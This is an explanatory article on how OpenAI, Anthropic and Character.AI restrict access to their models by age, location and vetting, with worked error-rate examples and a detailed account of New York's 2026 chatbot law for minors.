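# How access to advanced AI models is restricted by age, identity and trust, and how well the restrictions hold

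## What restricting access to an AI model involves

Restricting access to an AI model means deciding who may use it and, in some cases, which version each person gets. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, gives a separate version to users it believes are under 18, and serves only the countries on a published list. Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, accepts only adults and refuses people and businesses in China and some other places. It also limits its Claude Mythos models to organisations it has vetted.

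These controls depend on who the user is, whereas other safeguards depend on what is being requested. A safety classifier, for example, is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a chapter written at the University of Oxford, illustrates the difference with medical diagnosis. A developer that wants to keep its language model from being used for diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model unchanged, vet users and deny access to anyone who hopes to use it for diagnosis.

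### Hosted and open-weight models

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that suitable software can run. The developer may keep the file on its own computers and let people send requests to the model over the internet, which makes it a hosted model. Or the developer may publish the file, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

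A provider can refuse a user only if it hosts the model, because every request then passes through the provider. It can demand a login, note where the connection comes from and close the account. Someone running a downloaded copy needs nothing more from the developer, who may not know that the copy exists. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can still do after release: monitor usage, cap the number of requests, detect anomalous activity, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded.

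A developer could give the file only to people it trusts, but Shevlane warns that the developer could not take the file back if it changed its mind, and that recipients could pass it on. Licence keys that expire would help a little, but the developer still could not directly monitor how people used the model. Hosting also restricts access only as long as the file does not leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first, planning to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

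### The routes to a hosted model

People reach a hosted model in several ways, and the provider learns a different amount about them in each.

- With a consumer account, a person signs up for ChatGPT or Claude directly. The provider has a stated age, a connection, perhaps a payment card, and a growing record of conversations.
- The API is the interface through which other software sends requests to the model. The account holder is usually a developer or a company.
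- A cloud reseller sells the model alongside its other computing services and deals with the customer itself. When Anthropic tightened its ownership rules in 2025, The Decoder reported that the ban covered organisations using Claude through cloud services as well as direct customers.
- A third-party app, say a homework helper, passes its users' questions on through the API. The provider knows the app's developer and may know nothing about the pupil.
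- A contractor's system is a further way in. A firm that works for the provider or for an approved customer may hold working access for its own staff, and whoever gets into the firm's systems may reach the model too.

The less directly a user deals with the provider, the more the control depends on checks by others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that from 20 November 2026 OpenAI screens outside services that connect users directly to its models, and that these services must meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations.

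### Five steps

Every access control has five parts. The first is an eligibility rule, which states who may use what. The provider usually writes this rule, but a government can impose one, as the Trump administration did with its June 2026 export order, which Gizmodo described as a ban on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The second part is evidence about the user, and the third is a decision, which the provider makes by comparing the evidence with the rule. The fourth is enforcement, in which the provider refuses the user, supplies a restricted version or suspends the account. The fifth is appeal, which gives the user a chance to have a wrong decision reversed.

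Suppose a 15-year-old boy enters a false date of birth. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, whereas OpenAI allows him to use ChatGPT but intends him to use ChatGPT for Teens, its version with extra protections for minors.

A stated birthday is the weakest evidence of age because anyone can type a false one, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic relies on it alone. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some signals the company uses to infer age: the general topics of conversation, the times of day someone uses ChatGPT, how and when the account is active, and how long it has existed. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* mentions "indicators of minor activity" without listing them. A minor who uses a phone may be identified sooner, because laws in certain US states require app stores to verify ages and share the result with app developers. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access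 restriction* explains that the Claude mobile app uses this information to stop minors from signing up or signing in.

Suppose both companies correctly decide that he is probably a minor. OpenAI may decide this months after he signs up, because its prediction changes as the account accumulates activity. His Claude account stops working, but his ChatGPT account stays active with limits on content such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay. OpenAI also sends him an email and a prompt to verify his age.

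Users of either company's model appeal by supplying better evidence of their age. OpenAI sends them to an outside company, Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. Anthropic uses another company, Yoti, which can estimate age from a selfie, check an identity document or accept proof of age from its own app. If these checks work, the boy will fail them. He can then keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections, but he is not allowed to keep using Claude.

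An imaginary student in Shanghai would be restricted by location. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports the API and treats everywhere else as unsupported. The evidence of her location is mostly circumstantial, namely where her device connects from and where her payment method comes from. She may be unable to sign up, since OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* describes an error message for anyone who tries to register or create an API key from an unlisted place. If she already has an account, OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that using it from Shanghai may lead to a block or suspension, and that a payment method from outside the listed countries will lead to a block.

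Anthropic may ask a user to verify their identity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that access from an unsupported region can lead to this check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical government document, may also require a live selfie, and allows several attempts if a photo is blurred. Anthropic may still close an account after verification, for reasons that include an unsupported location and being under 18.

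Users who think Anthropic banned them by mistake can appeal through a form, which they can open only while logged in to the banned account. Its safeguards team can then investigate. An appeal will not help the student, who really is in Shanghai, because appeals address whether the provider applied a rule correctly, not objections to the rule itself.

### Two kinds of error

A control can fail in two ways. False acceptance means admitting someone the rule excludes, as when the 15-year-old keeps the adult version of ChatGPT. False rejection means excluding or restricting someone the rule admits, such as an adult whose account moves into ChatGPT for Teens.

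Location restrictions, like age restrictions, can fail to stop excluded users and can also block legitimate ones. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported in 2025 that some users in China reach ChatGPT or Claude through VPNs, services that make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. OpenAI acknowledges that a customer who goes online in an unsupported region may still see the unsupported-country error after returning home. It suggests clearing the browser's cache and cookies or trying another browser. A traveller who cannot get back into the account can cancel the subscription only by asking support staff.

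Lowering one kind of error usually raises the other. For example, suppose that 900 adults and 100 minors use a chatbot, and an age prediction system scores each account from 0 to 100, with a higher score meaning that the user is more likely to be a minor. The provider restricts every account that scores at or above a cut-off.

| Cut-off | Minors missed (false acceptances) | Adults restricted (false rejections) |
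|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 of 100 | 9 of 900 |
| 50 | 20 of 100 | 45 of 900 |
| 30 | 5 of 100 | 180 of 900 |

The scores of the two groups overlap because some adults ask for help with school algebra and some teenagers write like adults. Any cut-off therefore misclassifies a few people, and moving it only changes which people. At a cut-off of 30, the system catches 95 of the 100 minors, but about two in three restricted accounts now belong to adults because there were so many more adults to begin with.

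Better evidence can reduce both errors at once because it separates the two groups' scores more clearly. It also takes more effort to provide and intrudes more on privacy, which is presumably why both companies first infer age from signals that are easy to collect, and ask for a face or document check only from accounts that look young. That second check can clear adults who were wrongly flagged, but it can't catch the minors whom the system missed, because the companies don't ask them for further evidence.

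Adults wrongly taken for children can't always regain access by appealing. In May 2026 a user of AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, wrote in *Help with age verification* (Seamus, 2026) that Anthropic had paused his Claude account because it took him for a child. He said that the age check never recognised his face and that the verification link would expire after 28 days. One forum post can't show how common this is, but it does show how an adult can stay locked out when the check meant to correct the mistake fails.

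Where a provider should set its cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a minor keeps a working account but can't see some content, while an adult whom Anthropic mistakes for one loses the account until he passes the check. Based on that difference alone, OpenAI can justify flagging users on weaker evidence. Neither company's help page states its cut-off or how many people it misclassifies, and OpenAI concedes only that age prediction "is not perfect".

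Some restrictions fail because the rule is faulty, even when the check makes neither kind of error. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic said that companies from unsupported regions were still getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. A more accurate location check would not have stopped them, because the subsidiaries really were elsewhere, so Anthropic changed the rule to exclude any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions.

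### History: from GPT-2 to structured access

Early attempts to control access worked by delaying release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. It instead released a version with 124 million parameters in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that the nine months gave OpenAI time to study each size before releasing the next. Meanwhile, four research partners, including Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International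 Studies, could work with the larger versions under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it made the full model available to anyone. But Solaiman and colleagues had mostly been watching public forums, and they admitted that states and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe. Students at Brown University had also published a similar model before the staged release ended, partly to show that it was feasible.

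OpenAI kept the weights of the successor, GPT-3, and in June 2020 offered the model through an API, in a private trial for which people had to apply. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, the models were too large and expensive for most people to run, and the company could respond to misuse more easily if it could adjust access after release. Staff reviewed each product built on the API before it went live, asking how open-ended it was, how its developer planned to deal with misuse and who its end users were. By September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications to use the API (OpenAI, 2020). In November 2021 it removed the waiting list for developers "in supported countries", citing better safeguards (OpenAI, 2021).

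Shevlane named this arrangement "structured access" in January 2022. It lets people use a model without giving them enough information to rebuild or alter it. It needs controls on use, which govern who may do what with the model, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from removing the controls on use. GPT-3 met this definition. Shevlane classed GPT-2 as "selective disclosure" instead, because OpenAI had only chosen which files to publish and had no control over them after that.

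He also addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies that run the models. He answered that governments could set the terms, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. How well this would limit the companies' power depends on the rules governments write.

In 2026 most people can use a hosted model without joining a waiting list or stating a purpose, and providers look for people to exclude mainly among existing users. GPT-3's reviewers mainly asked what an application would do. Providers now also ask how old users are, where they live, who owns the companies they work for and, for a few models, whether they have passed vetting.

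## Whether minors are excluded or given a restricted version

Anthropic turns away users it believes are minors, whereas OpenAI moves them to ChatGPT for Teens. Character.AI was built for open-ended conversations with invented characters. Since November 2025, it has let teenagers keep their accounts but not have those conversations, which puts its policy between exclusion and a restricted version.

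The choice between excluding minors and giving them a restricted version affects most teenagers in the United States. In a Pew Research Center survey published in December 2025, 64 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they used chatbots, and about three in ten said they used them daily.

Google admits younger children than OpenAI does, having begun in 2025 to open its Gemini chatbot to under-13s whose parents manage their accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is changing its rules under legal pressure. In August 2026 it reached a settlement over teenagers' use of social media. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reported that a New Mexico court ordered Meta the same month to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those involving AI chatbots.

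### What ChatGPT for Teens restricts

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. OpenAI places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if its system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI describes it in *ChatGPT for Teens* as "the same capable ChatGPT" with added protections. The restrictions mostly affect which subjects the model will discuss and how, and the teen version should be as good at algebra as the adult version.

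Most of the content restrictions come from a setting called Reduce sensitive content. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, it covers:

- graphic violence and gore
- viral challenges that could encourage risky or harmful behaviour
- roleplay that is violent, sexual or romantic
- material that shames people for their bodies, encourages unhealthy diets or holds up extreme ideals of beauty
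- anything else that is sensitive or unsuitable for minors, a category OpenAI does not define further.

The setting makes ChatGPT more cautious about these subjects but does not block all of them outright, and OpenAI does not guarantee that every answer will be suitable. A pupil can presumably still get help with an essay on the Battle of the Somme, perhaps without the most graphic details.

OpenAI also restricts how ChatGPT presents itself. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) says the model should not use romantic language with under-18s, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Banning romantic roleplay would not be enough to prevent dependence, because a lonely teenager can come to depend on a chatbot without any roleplay. The teen version also suggests breaks and has no advertising. If a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on homework, it suggests Study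 Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of giving the answer.

OpenAI has started publishing tests of how its models handle difficult prompts from under-18s, on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. The tests can show whether the model follows OpenAI's rules, but not whether teenagers are better off for using it.

### What parents can control and see

A parent can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's and then manage eleven settings. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists these settings and their defaults.

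| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On |
| Use of the teenager's chats to improve OpenAI's models | On |
| Saved memories, which personalise answers | On where available |
| Health, which can connect to the teenager's health data | On where available |
| Internet access for code that ChatGPT runs | On |
| Built-in web browser | On |
| Voice conversations | On |
| Image generation | On |
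| Study mode at the start of new chats | Off |
| Study hours, when new chats start in study mode | Off |
| Quiet hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT | Off |

Quiet hours do nothing until a parent sets a schedule. The sensitive-content setting is already on for every teen account, linked or not. Teenagers cannot turn it off, and the only change a parent can make is to relax it.

Parents cannot read their children's conversations, either live or afterwards. OpenAI may notify them if trained reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm or signs of disordered eating, or if it permanently closes a child's account over conversations about violence. It is gradually adding notices for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends the account over concerns about harm to others. A notice briefly describes the concern but includes no transcript, and OpenAI's support staff will not provide one.

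A parent's account can be linked to a teenager's only if the teenager agrees, and either of them can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI tells the parent, who loses both the settings and the safety notices. The content filter stays on because it depends on the account's age category. The arrangement works well enough for families that have agreed on some rules, but a parent can't keep the controls in place if the teenager wants to remove them.

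### Character.AI's ban

Character.AI tried a restricted version for minors before it banned them from open-ended chat. It filtered the characters available to them, limited romantic conversations, notified users of the time they spent and gave parents a tool for following their children's activity. In an interview reprinted in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that the company had already lost much of its under-18 audience because of these measures. He expected the ban to be just as unpopular.

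The company announced the ban on 29 October 2025, to take full effect by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would limit minors to two hours of chat a day until then and gradually reduce the limit. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters.

It is hard to say how many people the ban affected. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reported that the service had about 20 million monthly users, fewer than 10 per cent of whom said they were under 18. That figure excludes minors who lied about their age, and the ban gave those who had been truthful a reason to lie. Child safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that it raised questions about how the company would verify ages.

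Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale of the business or its data must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A new owner could drop restrictions that the company had adopted voluntarily, but not those required by law.

### New York's law

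New York's law, S9051B, is the most detailed of the American laws described here. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and its text sets an effective date of 1 January 2027. The law forbids companies to offer minors twelve kinds of chatbot feature, so a company must either remove those features for minors or keep minors out.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies to any "covered AI companion", a term that includes any generative AI system that people can write or speak to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This definition appears to cover ChatGPT and Claude as well as companion apps such as Character.AI and its competitors.

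The law exempts customer service chatbots and tools that provide research, technical help or efficiency improvements, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. A bank's chatbot that can discuss only the bank's accounts would therefore be exempt, but a homework helper that will also chat about football probably would not be. The law also exempts systems that a business uses internally.

The Business Council of New York State, a lobby group, complained in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft of this definition covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. Legislators later replaced the draft's term, "advanced chatbot", with "covered AI companion", but kept the wording the Council had objected to. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) also reads the definition broadly, but notes that no court or regulator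 has yet ruled on whether it includes general-purpose chatbots.

The law bars features that:

1. suggest that the chatbot is human, is alive or experiences human emotions
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
3. present answers as the chatbot's personal opinions or as emotional appeals
4. flatter the user
5. raise the user's emotions without being asked, beyond a direct response to a prompt
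6. use health information or other personal matters that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session
7. deceive minors about the fact that the chatbot is a machine without feelings
8. simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies in regulations
9. encourage or help with suicide, self-injury or disordered eating, the illegal use of alcohol or drugs, or the abuse of either
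10. encourage the user to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from other people or avoid seeking help
11. put user engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
12. produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

OpenAI already aims to meet several of these requirements in its teen version, such as those on implied feelings and sexual content. The memory feature looks harder to reconcile with the law. Saved memories are on by default for teenagers where the feature is available, but the sixth item forbids a chatbot to use personal matters from any previous session. The same item could affect Health. The law makes no exception for parental permission, so OpenAI will probably have to change ChatGPT's memory feature for teenagers in New York.

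Other items are vague. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quoted Justine Gluck, an analyst at the data protection nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, as saying that several categories were broadly worded or undefined. She asked where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. If a pupil asks a chatbot whether her essay is any good, praise might count as flattery and criticism as a personal opinion. A company worried about fines could make its chatbot refuse to answer, which would make it a poor study aid.

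#### Why the law also reaches adults

A company may provide the twelve features to a user in New York only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the company has used a permitted method to determine this.

The law needs both conditions because "covered minor" includes only people whom the company actually knows to be under 18. Without the requirement to check ages, a company could protect itself by never asking. The requirement also means that a company may not provide the features to a 45-year-old whose age it hasn't checked.

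To serve that 45-year-old lawfully, the company must check his age or give him a chatbot without the twelve features. He can't just type in a date of birth, because until the state's detailed rules on age checks are in force, a company may take a user's word only if the user claims to be a minor. The company must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either work without a government document or keep the user anonymous to the company. It may use the information only for the age check, and must delete it immediately after the attempted check unless another law requires otherwise.

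Anthropic's adults-only rule does not exempt it from these requirements. Anthropic accepts a user's statement that they are an adult unless it detects signs of a minor, but in New York that statement is not enough. Anthropic could argue that watching for signs of minors is itself a reasonable way to check age, and OpenAI could say the same of its age predictions. The law does not settle whether either method would be acceptable for a user who has never provided a facial image or an identity document.

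#### Penalties

The attorney general, Letitia James, can seek fines of up to $25,000 per violation. She can also ask a court to stop the conduct, award damages and make the company give up its profits. A court can order the company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data, which could cost an AI company far more than the fines.

The law does not define what counts as one violation. If a court counted each user as one violation, a company that gave the features to 10,000 New Yorkers whose ages it had not checked could owe up to $250 million. If the court counted each message, the total could be much larger.

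Users cannot sue under the law, so its effect will depend heavily on James's office, which helped draft the bill and will write the regulations. The law protects only users who are physically in New York, so a company with a separate New York version must know its users' locations as well as their ages.

### Other laws and school bans

Earlier state laws demanded less. New York's earlier law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. According to the public radio station WSHU (2025), the law requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users at risk to a crisis centre and remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users. For users it knows to be minors, a company must also provide regular reminders and protection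 from sexually explicit material, but it does not have to find out which users are minors. Unlike New York's new law, SB 243 lets people who suffer harm sue.

In September 2026 California added a law that requires chatbot developers to publish a child safety risk assessment every year and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Companies have more freedom under this approach than under New York's because they can choose how to reduce a risk, as long as they can defend the choice to an auditor. The approach may also adapt better to new products, although much depends on how demanding the auditors are. Gluck told Levy that other states could copy either approach.

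Bills in Congress have proposed both excluding minors and letting parents restrict their use. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot providers to verify users' ages. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and disable rewards and notifications. In late October 2026, Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI, while President Trump was warning the states not to regulate it.

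Australia has gone further than most countries. Industry codes that took effect there in March 2026 require AI companion services to keep sexual and self-harm material from minors, and to check users' ages if the service could produce such material. The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum age for chatbots, but it prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

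Schools can restrict access too. Education Week reported in September 2026 that the two largest American school districts had announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Districts have little control over the accounts pupils use at home, however, and OpenAI designed ChatGPT for Teens to support learning outside the classroom. A 14-year-old in Los Angeles may therefore be unable to use a chatbot in class but still use one for help with homework.

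### The argument over exclusion

The case for excluding minors rests largely on harm to particular children. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill in the state Assembly, cited Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges he died by suicide because of his interactions with ChatGPT. Other families have sued Character.AI over suicides and self-harm. Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits about minors, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*.

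State governments have brought their own cases. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that in 2025 Character.AI's chatbots encouraged users, including some children, to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce this behaviour, but the company had added safety measures by then.

On 14 October 2026, eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, sued OpenAI, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the complaints shared lawyers and long identical passages. Eight lawsuits put more pressure on OpenAI than one, but because of this overlap they are not eight independent findings of harm.

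Lawsuits cannot show how common such harm is, and cases that settle leave the allegations untested. The lawsuits are still a reason to take rare harms seriously, because better homework help for other teenagers cannot easily outweigh a teenager's death.

Another argument is that a restricted version cannot solve the problem, because a filter can recognise a graphic description or a request for sexual roleplay, but emotional dependence can develop over weeks of conversations in which every message looks harmless. Character.AI's experience offers some support for this, since it tried filters and limits before ending open-ended chat. But the company also faced lawsuits and pressure from regulators, so its decision does not prove that the filters had failed.

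*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes banning chatbots for all minors because a ban would also take away the benefits of using them. Ambrose accepts that recent suicides and violence show a need for regulation, but prefers rules aimed at specific dangers, such as conversations about suicide, together with better parental controls. Nearly 100 chatbot bills had been introduced in the states by August 2026, and Ambrose fears a patchwork of laws that would be hard to comply with and would do little for children.

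The best evidence of those benefits comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in keeping teenagers as users. OpenAI reports that 18 million people a week use ChatGPT's interactive maths and science features, but this figure includes adults and does not show how much users learn. The company also says its early evaluation of tools like Study Mode showed promising gains in student performance. This evidence is more relevant, but a company's early evaluation of its own product is a weak basis for a policy covering every teenager.

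Excluding minors is easier to defend for a companion app than for a general assistant, because a teenager barred from Claude loses help with chemistry and programming, while one barred from Character.AI's characters loses a form of entertainment. But general assistants are not necessarily safer. The Raine family's allegations concern ChatGPT, and a teenager can confide in the same chatbot that helps with homework. Excluded teenagers may also move to a service with weaker protections.

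Ambrose's other main objection is that age checks inconvenience adults and make companies collect more personal information. This is a good objection to New York's law, but it has little to do with whether minors should be excluded, because OpenAI has to tell minors from adults to restrict them, just as Anthropic does to turn them away. A company can restrict minors without checking ages only by giving everyone the version made for teenagers, which many adults would dislike.

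Ambrose proposes a "child flag" instead. A parent would mark a phone or computer once as belonging to a child, and its operating system would send that signal to apps and websites. Services would have to check for the signal and block the child from age-restricted content. Adults would not have to prove their age.

A device without a flag could belong to an adult or to a child whose parents never set one, so the proposal would mostly help children whose parents already pay attention to what they do online. It also would not satisfy New York's law, because a missing flag does not establish that a user is an adult. New York puts more of the burden on adults so that protection does not depend on a parent changing a setting. Whether that is a good trade depends on how accurate and intrusive the age checks turn out to be.

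## Guessing a user's age from behaviour and conversation

The simplest age check is to ask for a date of birth. Someone who claims to be 15 gives up features and has little reason to lie, so OpenAI puts that person in ChatGPT for Teens without checking further. A claim to be 30 is much less reliable, because a 15-year-old who wants the adult version will make the same claim. For *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), testers at Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, opened Claude accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds just by entering false ages. Heise's *Youth protection* pointed out that ChatGPT's earlier safeguards for adolescents had no effect if teenagers lied about their age or didn't log in.

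Age prediction supplements the birthday a user enters with evidence from how they use their account. This evidence is harder to fake, because a minor posing as an adult would have to avoid every mention of exams, school timetables and curfews over, say, a year of use. Prediction probably can't do much about people who don't log in, because they leave little history to examine.

### How weak signals combine

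No single habit proves that someone is a minor, so a prediction system has to combine many weak clues. OpenAI hasn't published how its model works, but invented numbers can illustrate the principle.

Suppose that 5 per cent of a chatbot's users are minors, so the odds that a new user is a minor are 1 to 19. The user asks about quadratic equations, which minors do four times as often as adults, and the odds rise to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 per cent. The account is also busiest in the late afternoon, which is three times as common among minors, and the probability rises to about 39 per cent. Then the user asks about remortgaging a flat, which adults do 20 times as often as minors, and the probability falls to about 3 per cent.

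Multiplying the odds in this way is correct only if the clues are independent. A maths teacher asks about quadratic equations and may also be busiest after school, so for teachers the second clue adds less than the calculation assumes. A model trained on many accounts can learn some of these overlaps, but it will still have trouble with adults whose lives resemble a teenager's and teenagers who mostly ask about adult subjects.

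### OpenAI's system

On 20 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* that it was introducing the system on ChatGPT's consumer plans, with the European Union to follow within weeks. Besides the topics, times of use and account age described earlier, the model considers patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The stated age is therefore still evidence, but other signals can outweigh it. OpenAI expected to learn from the rollout which signals improved accuracy, so the mix of signals may have changed since.

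If OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, or has incomplete information, it defaults to the version for under-18s. Its *Building towards age prediction* (2025) had already set out this policy and acknowledged that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle. The default reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. A new account has almost no history, so if every gap in the information counted against the user, every adult would start in the teen version. OpenAI must therefore accept some uncertainty, but it hasn't said how much.

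When an account moves into ChatGPT for Teens, its owner can see the age category in the account settings but can't edit the date of birth there. Adults who don't mind the restrictions can generally ignore the prompt to verify their age, but OpenAI warns that some accounts may receive a separate notice requiring verification.

OpenAI keeps revising its age predictions, so an account can also move out of the teen version if the system later classifies its owner as an adult.

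Each time a system predicts an adult's age, it may wrongly flag them. If a system made a new prediction every month and each one wrongly flagged 1 per cent of adults, about 11 per cent would be flagged at least once in a year, assuming the errors were independent. The real figure would be lower, because an adult who is classified correctly one month will probably be classified correctly the next. Even so, the error rate for a single prediction understates how many adults will eventually be wrongly flagged.

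The system stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it with a selfie or a document. An adult who has passed the check should therefore never have to repeat it because of a new prediction. A minor who passes by mistake could also benefit, because the system would no longer look for signs that the result was wrong.

### Anthropic's system

Anthropic looks for minors in order to remove them. The method it described around the end of 2025 depended mostly on what users said about themselves. If a user mentioned being under 18 in a conversation, a classifier flagged it for review, and Anthropic disabled the account if it confirmed that the user was a minor. Anthropic was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user was under 18.

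Under a broader rule in place by May 2026, Anthropic disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor and reinstates them if the user passes an age check. It is unclear whether a person still reviews the evidence before Anthropic disables an account.

A direct statement of age is fairly reliable evidence, but a minor can avoid detection by not making one. It can also mislead, because "I'm 15" may be a line in a novelist's draft or part of a question that a mother is typing for her son. Using subtler signs should catch more of the minors who don't state their age, but it should also misidentify more adults as minors.

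Common Sense Media tested Claude in January and February 2026, before Anthropic published the newer rule. In early conversations, Claude repeatedly asked the testers how old they were, and if they avoided the question it treated them as teenagers. But it didn't ask consistently when given similar prompts, and starting a new chat removed any special restrictions. Users could also delete information about their age from the profile that Claude used to personalise its answers. Claude kept talking to testers even after they had given substantial evidence that they were teenagers.

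These results come from an older system, and the assessment doesn't give a detection rate. But they suggest why a provider needs to record signs of a user's age on their account. Otherwise, a teenager the model identifies as one in one conversation can start another and get an adult's answers.

### What is known about accuracy

Neither company appears to have published an error rate for its detection system. The Wall Street Journal reported one leaked figure for OpenAI's system in an article about a planned "adult mode" for erotic conversations. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the system at one point misidentified minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would be completely foolproof.

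The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* compared the 12% error rate with ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 and concluded that millions of teenagers could have gained access to erotic chats. Multiplying the two figures gives 12 million, though the true number might have been lower because teenagers who give their real age get the teen version whatever the system predicts. OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely in March 2026, but minors whom the system mistakes for adults still get the ordinary adult version.

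The 12 per cent covers only false acceptances, meaning minors classed as adults. A system could reduce that figure to zero by classing everyone as a minor, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many adults the system misclassifies. The public evidence on those errors is anecdotal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up in the teen version. It suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions on subjects that interest teenagers might be responsible. Such complaints show that the mistakes happen, but not how often, because adults whom the system classes correctly have no reason to complain.

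### Why many of the flagged users are adults

Even a fairly accurate system can restrict more adults than minors. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5 per cent belong to minors, and the system correctly identifies 90 per cent of the minors but mistakes 5 per cent of the adults for minors. It would restrict 45,000 of the 50,000 minors and 47,500 of the 950,000 adults.

The balance changes with the share of minors among the users, even if the system's error rates stay the same:

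| Accounts belonging to minors | Minors found | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 49,500 | 85% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 47,500 | 51% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |

If 10 per cent of the accounts belong to minors, two in three flags are correct. The system is no better at telling a teenager from an adult, but there are more teenagers to find and slightly fewer adults to flag by mistake.

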